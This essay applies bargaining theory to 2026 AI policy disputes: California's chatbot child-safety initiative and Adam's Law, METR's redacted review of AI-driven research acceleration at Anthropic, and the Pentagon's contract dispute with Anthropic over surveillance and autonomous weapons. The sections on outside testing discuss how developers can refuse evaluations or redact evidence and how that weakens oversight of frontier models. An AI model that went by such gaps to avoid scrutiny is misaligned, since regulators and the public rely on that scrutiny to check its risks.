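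The likely expense made a ballot fight a more serious prospect. CalMatters noted that Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies had spent $200 million on a successful California initiative in 2020. According to Forlini's (2026) *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to a political committee that opposed state AI laws. Although that was a different campaign, it gave Common Sense some idea of what a fight could cost. Common Sense's chief executive, James Steyer, told reporters he would rather the legislature pass a similar law quickly, partly because it "would save us a lot of money", as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reported.

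### What each side dropped

On 9 January 2026, the two organisations announced that they had merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the act's author and called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. The authorship looks more mixed in the legal filing, because the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk submitted the merged text, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), as an amendment to initiative 25-0036, OpenAI's own December proposal. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* still includes the provisions of that proposal.

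Common Sense gave up the bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also gave up families' right to sue. Under the merged act, only the state's attorney general could enforce the new rules.

OpenAI gave up its position that the existing law was roughly enough. It accepted age estimation, annual risk assessments, parental controls and a yearly independent audit paid for by the developer. The act would also have banned targeting adverts at children based on their activity on other companies' sites and services, and selling children's data without a parent's consent. Some of these concessions probably required little of OpenAI, which had already announced in September 2025 that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', switch off features and receive alerts if a teenager was in acute distress.

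This closely resembles the three-issue trade, with the developer winning on liability and the advocacy group winning on audits and advertising. Both sides also got benefits that weren't in the text. Common Sense no longer had to campaign against OpenAI, and OpenAI got a partner that voters trusted. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said this trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate".

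### The people outside the room

On 4 February, eight people from technology accountability and children's groups sent legislators a letter listing eight objections to the deal (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). The most damaging objections were about liability. The attorney general could seek only $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was wilful, and only for procedural violations. The act also appeared to bar class actions, in which many people sue together, over harm that AI causes to children, including claims brought under other laws.

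Families might even have ended up with fewer rights than they already had. According to the letter, the limits on enforcement were in section 22605 of the Business and Professions Code, where Senate Bill 243 had given injured people the right to sue. Replacing that section would have removed this existing right, as well as dropping the stronger one that Common Sense had proposed.

The group's side also gained less from the trade than the headline suggested. Under the act, harm was severe only if it involved a serious bodily injury linked to suicide, self-harm or violent threats, so the risk assessments could leave out a child who suffered serious mental distress without physical injury. The audits would go to the attorney general, but the public could not read them. The attorney general could publish common findings without naming the companies responsible, as Bennett and colleagues pointed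 out, so a parent choosing a chatbot would have learned very little.

The groups also objected that the deal would be hard to change. Legislators could amend it only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. This was a serious drawback for a law about technology that changes every few months. CalMatters overstated the difficulty by reporting that the measure would amend the state constitution, when it would have amended an ordinary statute. Senator Steve Padilla, who had written Senate Bill 243, criticised the measure on the same mistaken basis.

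In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a wider coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. The coalition pointed out in its letter that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore negotiating over the rights of people like those suing it, none of whom had agreed to trade those rights away.

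LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reported Steyer's defence that he would use whatever political tool could get children most of what they needed. This is a better argument than his critics allowed. The governor had already vetoed one strong bill, and a right to sue doesn't help families if the measure containing it loses. In the three-issue example, the trade gives families 30 points. If the original initiative would have given them all 100 but had less than a 30% chance of passing, they would do better with the trade, assuming the merged measure was certain to pass.

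That calculation overstates the case for the merger, because families would still have had their rights under Senate Bill 243 if every initiative had failed. Those rights lower the chance of success needed to make fighting on worthwhile. Steyer also said polls showed that voters overwhelmingly supported stronger protections. If he was right, the original initiative's chances may have been well above 30%, although early polls don't measure the effect of an expensive opposing campaign.

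The other failure was in what Walton and McKersie called intraorganisational bargaining, the talks that negotiators have with their own side. Common Sense had been part of a loose coalition of child and consumer advocates, and John Bennett, one of the signatories, complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. Bennett would have expected an advocate to file an extremely strong initiative and use it as leverage in the legislature. By settling before the legislature had acted, Common Sense gave up both that leverage and its allies' support. Whether or not it had any right to speak for families, it plainly couldn't secure the other groups' agreement.

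Common Sense and OpenAI halted the campaign, and the 25 June deadline for qualifying for the November ballot passed, so voters never decided on the merged measure.

### How Adam's Law brought the claims back

Two parallel bills adopted the initiative's framework. Padilla wrote Senate Bill 1119, and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote Assembly Bill 2023. By April, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) was describing a package that again let families sue. Common Sense supported Senate Bill 1119, as did several of the groups that had attacked its deal with OpenAI.

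Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him.

Operators of companion chatbots must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. This is stricter than many other states' laws, which apply only once an operator knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most of the duties start on 1 July 2027. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications, and it must limit the child to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in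 a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), restores much of what Common Sense dropped in January, but usually in a weaker form.

| | Common Sense's initiative, October 2025 | Merged initiative, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can families sue under it? | Yes, for $5,000 per violation or triple their losses | No | Yes, for their actual losses |
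| Penalties the state can seek | $25,000 per violation | $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if wilful | $5,000 per child for negligence, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Independent audits | Yes, with public summaries | Every year, with no public reports | By 2029, then every two years, with public summaries |

Families can sue over violations of the crisis protocol, the default settings and the list of things that a chatbot must not do with a child. Only public prosecutors can use the act to pursue a missing audit or the sale of a child's data. A family claiming emotional harm must show serious emotional distress. Adam's Law also repeals Senate Bill 243's rules for minors, which let injured users claim at least $1,000 per violation. Families suing under the replacement rules must prove their actual losses. The law does not ban class actions, though, and it leaves families' rights under other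 laws in place. It also covers severe psychological harm, which the merged initiative had left out.

This law leaves out two of Common Sense's earlier demands. It does not ban phones in schools, and it regulates how companion chatbots behave with children instead of banning the risky ones. The change on chatbots was close to what Newsom had asked for in his veto message.

### What companies got before the signing

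The bill changed a lot between late June and September. The June version would have allowed punitive damages, which are extra payments meant to punish a defendant. It would also have required annual audits, given researchers access to audit data and made operators notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child was at substantial risk. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the audits were burdensome and the liability rules excessively punitive, and a group representing start-ups complained about costs.

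The final text of California's chatbot legislation dropped the punitive damages and the researchers' access. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't have to arrange audits until 2032. If there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, an operator can connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent. It must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported a stricter rule, that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

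In the three-issue example, advertising ended up near the halfway point. The June version required operators to prevent product advertising during chats with children. Under the final law, a company can't use personal information from a child's conversations to target adverts, or follow the child across other services to do so. It can still base adverts on the child's age, approximate location and device, and on interest in products that the child has expressed during the session. It may be hard to distinguish an interest in a product from personal information in a chat.

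OpenAI negotiated directly with the bill's three authors. According to Forlini, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". A person familiar with the talks called them intense at times but couldn't disclose which points had caused the most trouble, so it is hard to prove that anyone traded one clause for another. Some of the changes companies wanted also had other supporters. For example, Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had recommended audits every two years instead of every year.

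OpenAI publicly supported a law that lets families sue, eight months after backing a measure that didn't. Its alternatives had become worse. The initiative was on hold, so OpenAI could no longer ask voters to approve its preferred version that year, and the Senate had already passed the bill 39 to 0. OpenAI could still have hoped for another veto, but Newsom had promised a law, and opposing one named after Adam Raine would have been terrible publicity. Supporting the bill let OpenAI influence the details of a law it probably couldn't stop.

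The concession to Anthropic may have required the least sacrifice. Forlini reported that the company negotiated its way out of the bill because it doesn't allow users under 18. It isn't completely exempt, since any operator that excludes children must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. The other duties would have protected children who weren't supposed to be using its service. If the age checks work, Anthropic avoids those duties and no child loses a protection, which is closer to Follett's example of opening a window in the next room than to a compromise.

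The law as a whole is a fairer trade than the January merger. Legislators heard from groups that had been left out of that deal, and the families' right to sue survived, although in a narrower form. Some burdens still fall on people who had little say. Under the attorney general's proposed regulations, adults who use a chatbot in a web browser may have to submit to facial age estimation or show identification. A 13-year-old who uses a small company's companion app gets the same time limits as one who uses ChatGPT, but until 2032 the small company doesn't have to let an independent auditor check that the limits work.

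## Hidden information and distrust of the other side's offers

Negotiators in Thompson and Hastie's study earned more points when they had a better idea of what the other side wanted. Both sides could say what they want, but being honest can get them a worse deal. If Aruna admits that she would sell her house for £50,000, Mohan has no reason to offer £62,000. Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and if they exaggerate too much, they lose a deal that would have suited them both.

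### How exaggeration destroys deals

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, analyses a procedure in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose a developer is considering selling a system to a ministry. The developer's cost, which can include legal risk, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. The system's value to the ministry is also equally likely to be anything in that range, and the two figures are unrelated. Each side knows its own figure but only the range of the other's.

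If both wrote down their true figures, they would trade whenever the ministry's value exceeded the developer's cost, which is half the time. But a ministry that values the system at 70 can save money by bidding less than 70, at the risk of losing the contract. In the linear equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the ministry bids two thirds of its value plus 8⅓, and the developer asks for two thirds of its cost plus 25. A ministry with a value of 70 bids 55. A developer with a cost of 30 asks for 45, and they trade at 50. A developer with a cost of 48 asks for 57, so there is no deal, even though a deal would have created a total gain of 22 points.

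To see why 55 is the best bid, suppose the ministry raised it to 56. The developer is equally likely to ask for anything from 25 to about 92. The higher bid would add deals when the developer asks for between 55 and 56, each worth about 15 points to the ministry. But the ministry would also give up half a point more whenever the developer asks for between 25 and 55. That range is 30 times as wide, so the extra loss is 30 × 0.5 = 15, which cancels the gain.

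With these two formulas, the bid reaches the asking price only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. On a square chart of cost against value, those cases form a triangle with two sides of 75. Its area is 75 × 75 ÷ 2, or 9/32 of the square. A deal would create a gain in half of all cases, or 16/32, so the parties miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile deals.

| Procedure | How often they trade | Average gain per negotiation |
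|---|---|---|
| Both prices are honest | 16 in 32 | 16.7 points |
| Linear equilibrium | 9 in 32 | 14.1 points |
| Fixed price of 50, take it or leave it | 8 in 32 | 12.5 points |

The missed deals are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties lose about 16% of the available value, much less than the share of deals they miss. This is somewhat reassuring for a ministry buying office software, but less so when a deal worth little to the two negotiators would have been worth a lot to someone else.

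### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure the parties could use, including long talks and mediation, can save all of these deals.

The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller of a single item, who care only about their average gain. Only the buyer knows the item's value to it, and only the seller knows its own cost. The value and the cost are independent. Each could be any amount within its range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile. Either party can refuse a procedure it expects to lose from, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure makes the parties trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

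The difficulty is giving each party a reason to be honest. One way is to charge the ministry whatever cost the developer reports, and to pay the developer whatever value the ministry reports. Neither can then improve its own price by lying. But if the value is 70 and the cost is 30, the ministry pays 30 and the developer receives 70, so someone else has to supply the other 40. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that any procedure that secures every deal worth making needs a subsidy. In the 100-point example, the subsidy averages at least 16.7 points per negotiation, which equals the average gain from the deals. They also showed that no unsubsidised procedure in that example can produce a higher average gain than the linear equilibrium's 14.1 points.

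Relaxing the conditions can make agreement easier. If everyone knew that the value was above 60 and the cost below 55, both sides would always accept a fixed price of 58. Settling many issues together can also help. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein studied rules that limit how often each party can claim to care strongly. A developer negotiating over 50 similar uses could call only some of them vital, so it would do best to choose the ones that are. As the number of independent issues grows, the loss per issue from hidden information shrinks towards zero. Most deployment disputes, however, have only a few big issues, which are rarely independent.

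### Who knows what about an AI system

Developers usually know more than anyone else about what a system can do and how it fails, because they have the test results, the complaints and the unreleased models that their own staff use. Governments know more about how they intend to use a system, and they often can't share classified plans with a supplier. A developer unaware of those plans may insist on forbidding a use that the government never planned, and the government may be unable to reassure it.

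Governments can also be secretive about testing. In January 2026, the UK government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given its AI Security Institute access to their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government doesn't give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

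Outside groups generally know least. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this gap makes it hard for scientists outside the companies to take part in discussions of safety standards. A parents' group is in an even weaker position, because it may have to decide how much to give up for an audit without knowing how often the chatbot fails.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem probably understates the problem for AI, because it assumes that the developer's secret affects only the developer. If the secret is that the system often fails, the system is also worth less to the ministry buying it. The economist George Akerlof analysed this situation in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars.

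Suppose a system's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the developer knows the quality, and it would sell for any price above it. The ministry values the system at one and a half times its quality, so every sale could benefit both. But if the ministry offers 60, the developer accepts only when the quality is below 60. The systems the ministry gets then have an average quality of 30 and are worth 45 to it, so it loses 15 on average. It would also lose on average at any other price, so a sensible ministry buys nothing.

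### When an opponent's offer looks worse

In Akerlof's market, buyers take a seller's eagerness as a sign that the car is bad. People seem to treat opponents' offers similarly, thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), drawing on experiments with their colleagues at Stanford.

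In one experiment, researchers asked passers-by in the San Francisco area about a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to make deep cuts in their nuclear weapons. The researchers kept the terms the same but varied who they said had proposed them. Of the people told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

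Another experiment found that students thought less of a compromise when they believed it was about to be offered. At the time, Stanford was facing a dispute over whether to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. It could immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African police or military, or it could set a deadline for reforms and sell all the disputed shares if the reforms weren't made in time. When students believed that Stanford was about to choose the deadline, 85% rated the immediate sale as the bigger concession. Only 40% did when they believed that Stanford was about to choose the immediate sale, compared with 69% when they believed neither plan was imminent.

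*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same pattern in a much more bitter conflict. Israeli Jews judged a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs marked down a real Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. Jewish "hawks" also considered a proposal from their own, dovish government relatively bad for their people, while Jewish "doves" did not. So people can also devalue an offer from their own side if they don't trust whoever negotiated it.

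*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants and found that people judged the same information more favourably when it suited their politics. The average effect was moderate (a correlation of about 0.25) and similar for liberals and conservatives. Many of the experiments didn't involve offers, so they are better evidence for the general mechanism than for the large effects found at Stanford.

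It is unclear how much of this distrust is mistaken. Gorbachev knew more about Soviet missiles than pedestrians in San Francisco did, so they could reasonably wonder why he liked the plan. Stanford's students could also guess that the trustees would choose whichever plan changed least. But suspicion can mislead readers even when the terms are clear. They can check their judgment by imagining that someone else wrote the same text. The strongest objection to OpenAI and Common Sense's merged initiative still holds under this check, because repealing families' existing right to sue would have been just as bad in a measure written by a parents' group.

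### Whether outside testing can help

If developers could prove the quality of their systems for free, much of this distrust would disappear. The best developer would publish its results to avoid looking average. The next best would then have to publish too, and so on, until everyone would assume that a developer who stayed silent had a terrible system. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out this argument in 1981.

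Buyers can't rely on developers to disclose quality voluntarily when proof is expensive, as the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect the quality to be, and publishing proof costs the developer 10 points. A developer with a quality of 60 publishes and keeps 50. A developer below 20 stays silent, because buyers assume that silent developers average 10, and publishing would leave it with less than that. If proof costs 30 points, every developer below 60 stays silent, and buyers can't tell a terrible system from a fairly good one that is too expensive to prove.

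Disclosure can also weaken a party's bargaining position. Suppose the ministry in the 100-point example learned the developer's exact cost and could make a single final offer. It would offer barely more than that cost. Every worthwhile deal would go ahead, but the developer's average gain would fall from about 7 points to almost nothing.

An outside evaluator can reduce these problems by seeing the confidential evidence and publishing only its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the company's reason for granting evaluators access. Some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

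An outside evaluator can find weaknesses in a company's evidence even when it agrees with the company's conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models at the time were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but thought the evidence Anthropic had published was inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests.

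Testing still depends on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Mythos 5 and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. A developer that can refuse a test can bargain over the test's terms, including what the tester may publish.

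### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

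METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, but it was very unsure about that too.

The access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which nobody outside the company could have done without it. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that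 the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

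The redactions made a practical difference. METR's published benchmark analysis gives a speed-up of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A legislator might see no need for new rules if the figure were 1.1, but want emergency legislation if it were 2.9. METR had other evidence to help it choose between these figures, but its readers have to trust its judgement.

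METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result by claiming confidentiality. METR used a similar arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its 2026 Frontier Risk Report. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control.

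Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra thinks METR came close to this in its August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that a careful reader of the report can interpret the evidence about as well as its investigators.

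Cotra also argues that outside testing is limited because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are often too vague for anyone to verify, and researchers have no settled way of measuring that risk. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. In the bargaining models, the developer knows the truth and only has to reveal it. If the developer doesn't know it either, the parties need more research as well as more disclosure.

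### Anthropic's reason and Parliament's reply

Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If rapid progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to speeding it up would harm the public as well as the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders can't tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. This is Verrecchia's problem again, because when disclosure would hurt a company, it has the same reason to stay silent whether it is honest or evasive.

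Opinions differ on whether the exchange was worth it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if there would otherwise be no report, and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would get more evidence this time, but it could make companies less willing to let evaluators in voluntarily or to write down anything awkward.

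Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report in November. The company refused on 4 December. In the refusal, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

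Byrne (2026) replied that day, in a letter of the same title, with a smaller request: that the committee receive a copy in confidence by 11 December. Byrne argued that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety, and that commercial sensitivity might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee responsible for scrutiny.

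Byrne's offer to keep the full report confidential is a real concession, since the first request did not include it. It also answers most of Anthropic's stated objection, because rivals would learn nothing unless someone leaked the document. Anthropic would still face the risk of a leak, and it would set a precedent that other parliaments could use to ask for the same. The public still would not see the evidence, but it would no longer have to rely on METR alone to judge it.

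## Red lines, deadlines and threats

In Rubinstein's model, the ministry gains nothing by announcing that it will hold out for 80 points, because the developer doesn't believe it. The announcement would work if the ministry could make itself unable to accept less. *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, explains how a party can do this and why it is risky.

### Tying your own hands

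A negotiator can gain by making some of his own options worse. Schelling's example is a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet that he will not pay more than a certain price. Suppose Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000 for Aruna's house, bets a friend £25,000 that he won't pay more than £51,000. Paying £60,000 would now cost him £85,000, so he would rather lose the house. Aruna would accept anything above £50,000, so once she has seen the bet, her best choice is to sell for £51,000.

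The bet works only if Aruna knows about it and Mohan can't quietly cancel it. Organisations rarely place bets, but Schelling described other ways to get the same effect. A union leader can publicly promise members a certain wage, so that accepting less would humiliate him. A government can send a negotiator who has no authority to change the terms. Either can also argue that they would have to offer everybody else the same concession.

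A threat is a commitment to punish the other side for refusing, even though the punishment would also hurt the party that carries it out. Schelling pointed out that a threat has to come with a promise. The other side must believe that refusing will bring the punishment and that agreeing will prevent it.

Binding yourself to a minimum demand can backfire when the other side does it too. Suppose a developer and a ministry are dividing 100 points. Without a deal, the developer gets 20 and the ministry gets 40. Under Nash's rule, they would get 40 and 60. Now suppose the developer can bind itself to accept no less than 55, and the ministry can bind itself to accept no less than 75. If both do so, their demands total 130 points, so no deal is possible and they get only 20 and 40.

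| | Ministry stays flexible | Ministry binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays flexible | 40–60 | 25–75 |
| Developer binds itself | 55–45 | 20–40 (no deal) |

This is another game of Chicken. If neither side can see what the other is doing, then in one equilibrium each binds itself three times out of four. The talks then fail in 9 cases out of 16, and the developer averages about 29 points and the ministry about 49. Both would do better if neither could bind itself.

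When an opponent has committed itself to a position, Schelling advised helping it find an excuse, such as a new reading of the commitment, to retreat without seeming to break its word. Publicity and short deadlines make such excuses harder to find.

### Pretending to be stubborn

A party may not need to bind itself if the other side suspects that it will never give way. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, 2000) models bargainers who are probably flexible but have a small chance of being stubborn, which means always demanding the same share and never accepting less. That small chance gives flexible bargainers a reason to imitate stubborn ones.

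Suppose a developer and a ministry each demand 60 of 100 points, get nothing until they agree, and lose 10% of a deal's value for every month of delay. A side that gives in gets the remaining 40 points. If the developer waits another month, it loses about 4 points (10% of 40) but gains 20 if the ministry gives in, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that is at least 20%. In equilibrium, each side gives in at a rate of about 20% a month, which is just enough to keep the other waiting.

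As the months pass without a concession, each side looks more likely to be truly stubborn. If each starts with a 5% chance of being stubborn, that chance reaches 100% after about 15 months, by which time any flexible party has given in. Each side gets only 40 points on average, so the delay destroys a fifth of the value. If the ministry has a 20% chance of being stubborn and the developer still has 5%, the developer gives in immediately three times out of four. A slightly more convincing reputation for stubbornness is therefore worth a lot.

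Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (2002) that neither side gains from pretending to be stubborn if both can get more by leaving than by giving in, because the other side would leave.

### When money makes things worse

These models assume that enough of one thing can make up for losing another. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), using field experiments with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They asked participants about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them considered sacred, such as land in the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to their former homes.

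The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of the deal. One offered only peace in return for the concession. Another added a material benefit, such as a large amount of money. In the third, the other side also gave up something it considered sacred, a symbolic gesture with no material benefit for the participant.

Among people who thought the value was never negotiable, the money increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the symbolic concession reduced both. People who cared about the issue but didn't treat it as sacred responded to the money more as an economist would expect.

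A war over land is very different from a software contract, and a company's stated principles can also be good marketing. But if a red line is sincere, the experiments suggest that offering more money may be counterproductive, and that the other side should look for something of its own to give up.

### The contract and the directive

The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic involved public commitments, a deadline, threats, and limits that one side considered a matter of conscience. The best record of the talks is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts.

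US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets without a human. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

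In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

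On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. Whether or not Hegseth meant the order as a bargaining tactic, it had the effects Schelling described. Michael now had instructions from above, and any exception for Anthropic would encourage other suppliers to ask for their own.

Anthropic also made it harder for itself to back down. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled repression, and repeated the argument to the New York Times in February. The company said that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". After that, Amodei would have lost credibility with staff and customers, as well as with the Pentagon, if he had given way.

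### The last four days

Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

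If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, and bar it from working with any federal agency or anyone affiliated with the department. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on securing supplies for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

The first threat put far more money at stake than the contract did. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the contract's value. In Nash's 1953 bargaining model, a party should get a better deal when its threat would hurt the other side much more than itself.

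The threats did not work. On 26 February, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede". He offered to help the department switch to another supplier, and called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. A customer that depends on a supplier it doesn't trust could reasonably hold both views. The threats are harder to defend as policies, since one would remove Claude from the department's systems and the other would force Anthropic to keep it there.

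Most of what outsiders know about the final hours comes from *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, by New York Times reporters Frenkel, Metz and Barnes. They interviewed a dozen unnamed people with knowledge of the talks, who may have wanted to make their own side look reasonable.

According to these sources, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Michael on 25 February, and they drafted a rough framework within a day. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but negotiated the right to add technical guardrails, so Michael had a deal almost ready when the deadline with Anthropic arrived. People on both sides of the Anthropic talks still thought they disagreed over only a few words about surveillance.

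President Trump posted at 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Department of War would have six months to phase it out. Sources told Frenkel and colleagues that Michael was on the phone with Anthropic executives at the time and that the talks continued anyway.

They said the final disagreement was over commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web-browsing records. Michael wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of this data. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a law that regulates spying for foreign intelligence, but it wanted a legally binding promise that the department would not use Claude on the commercial data.

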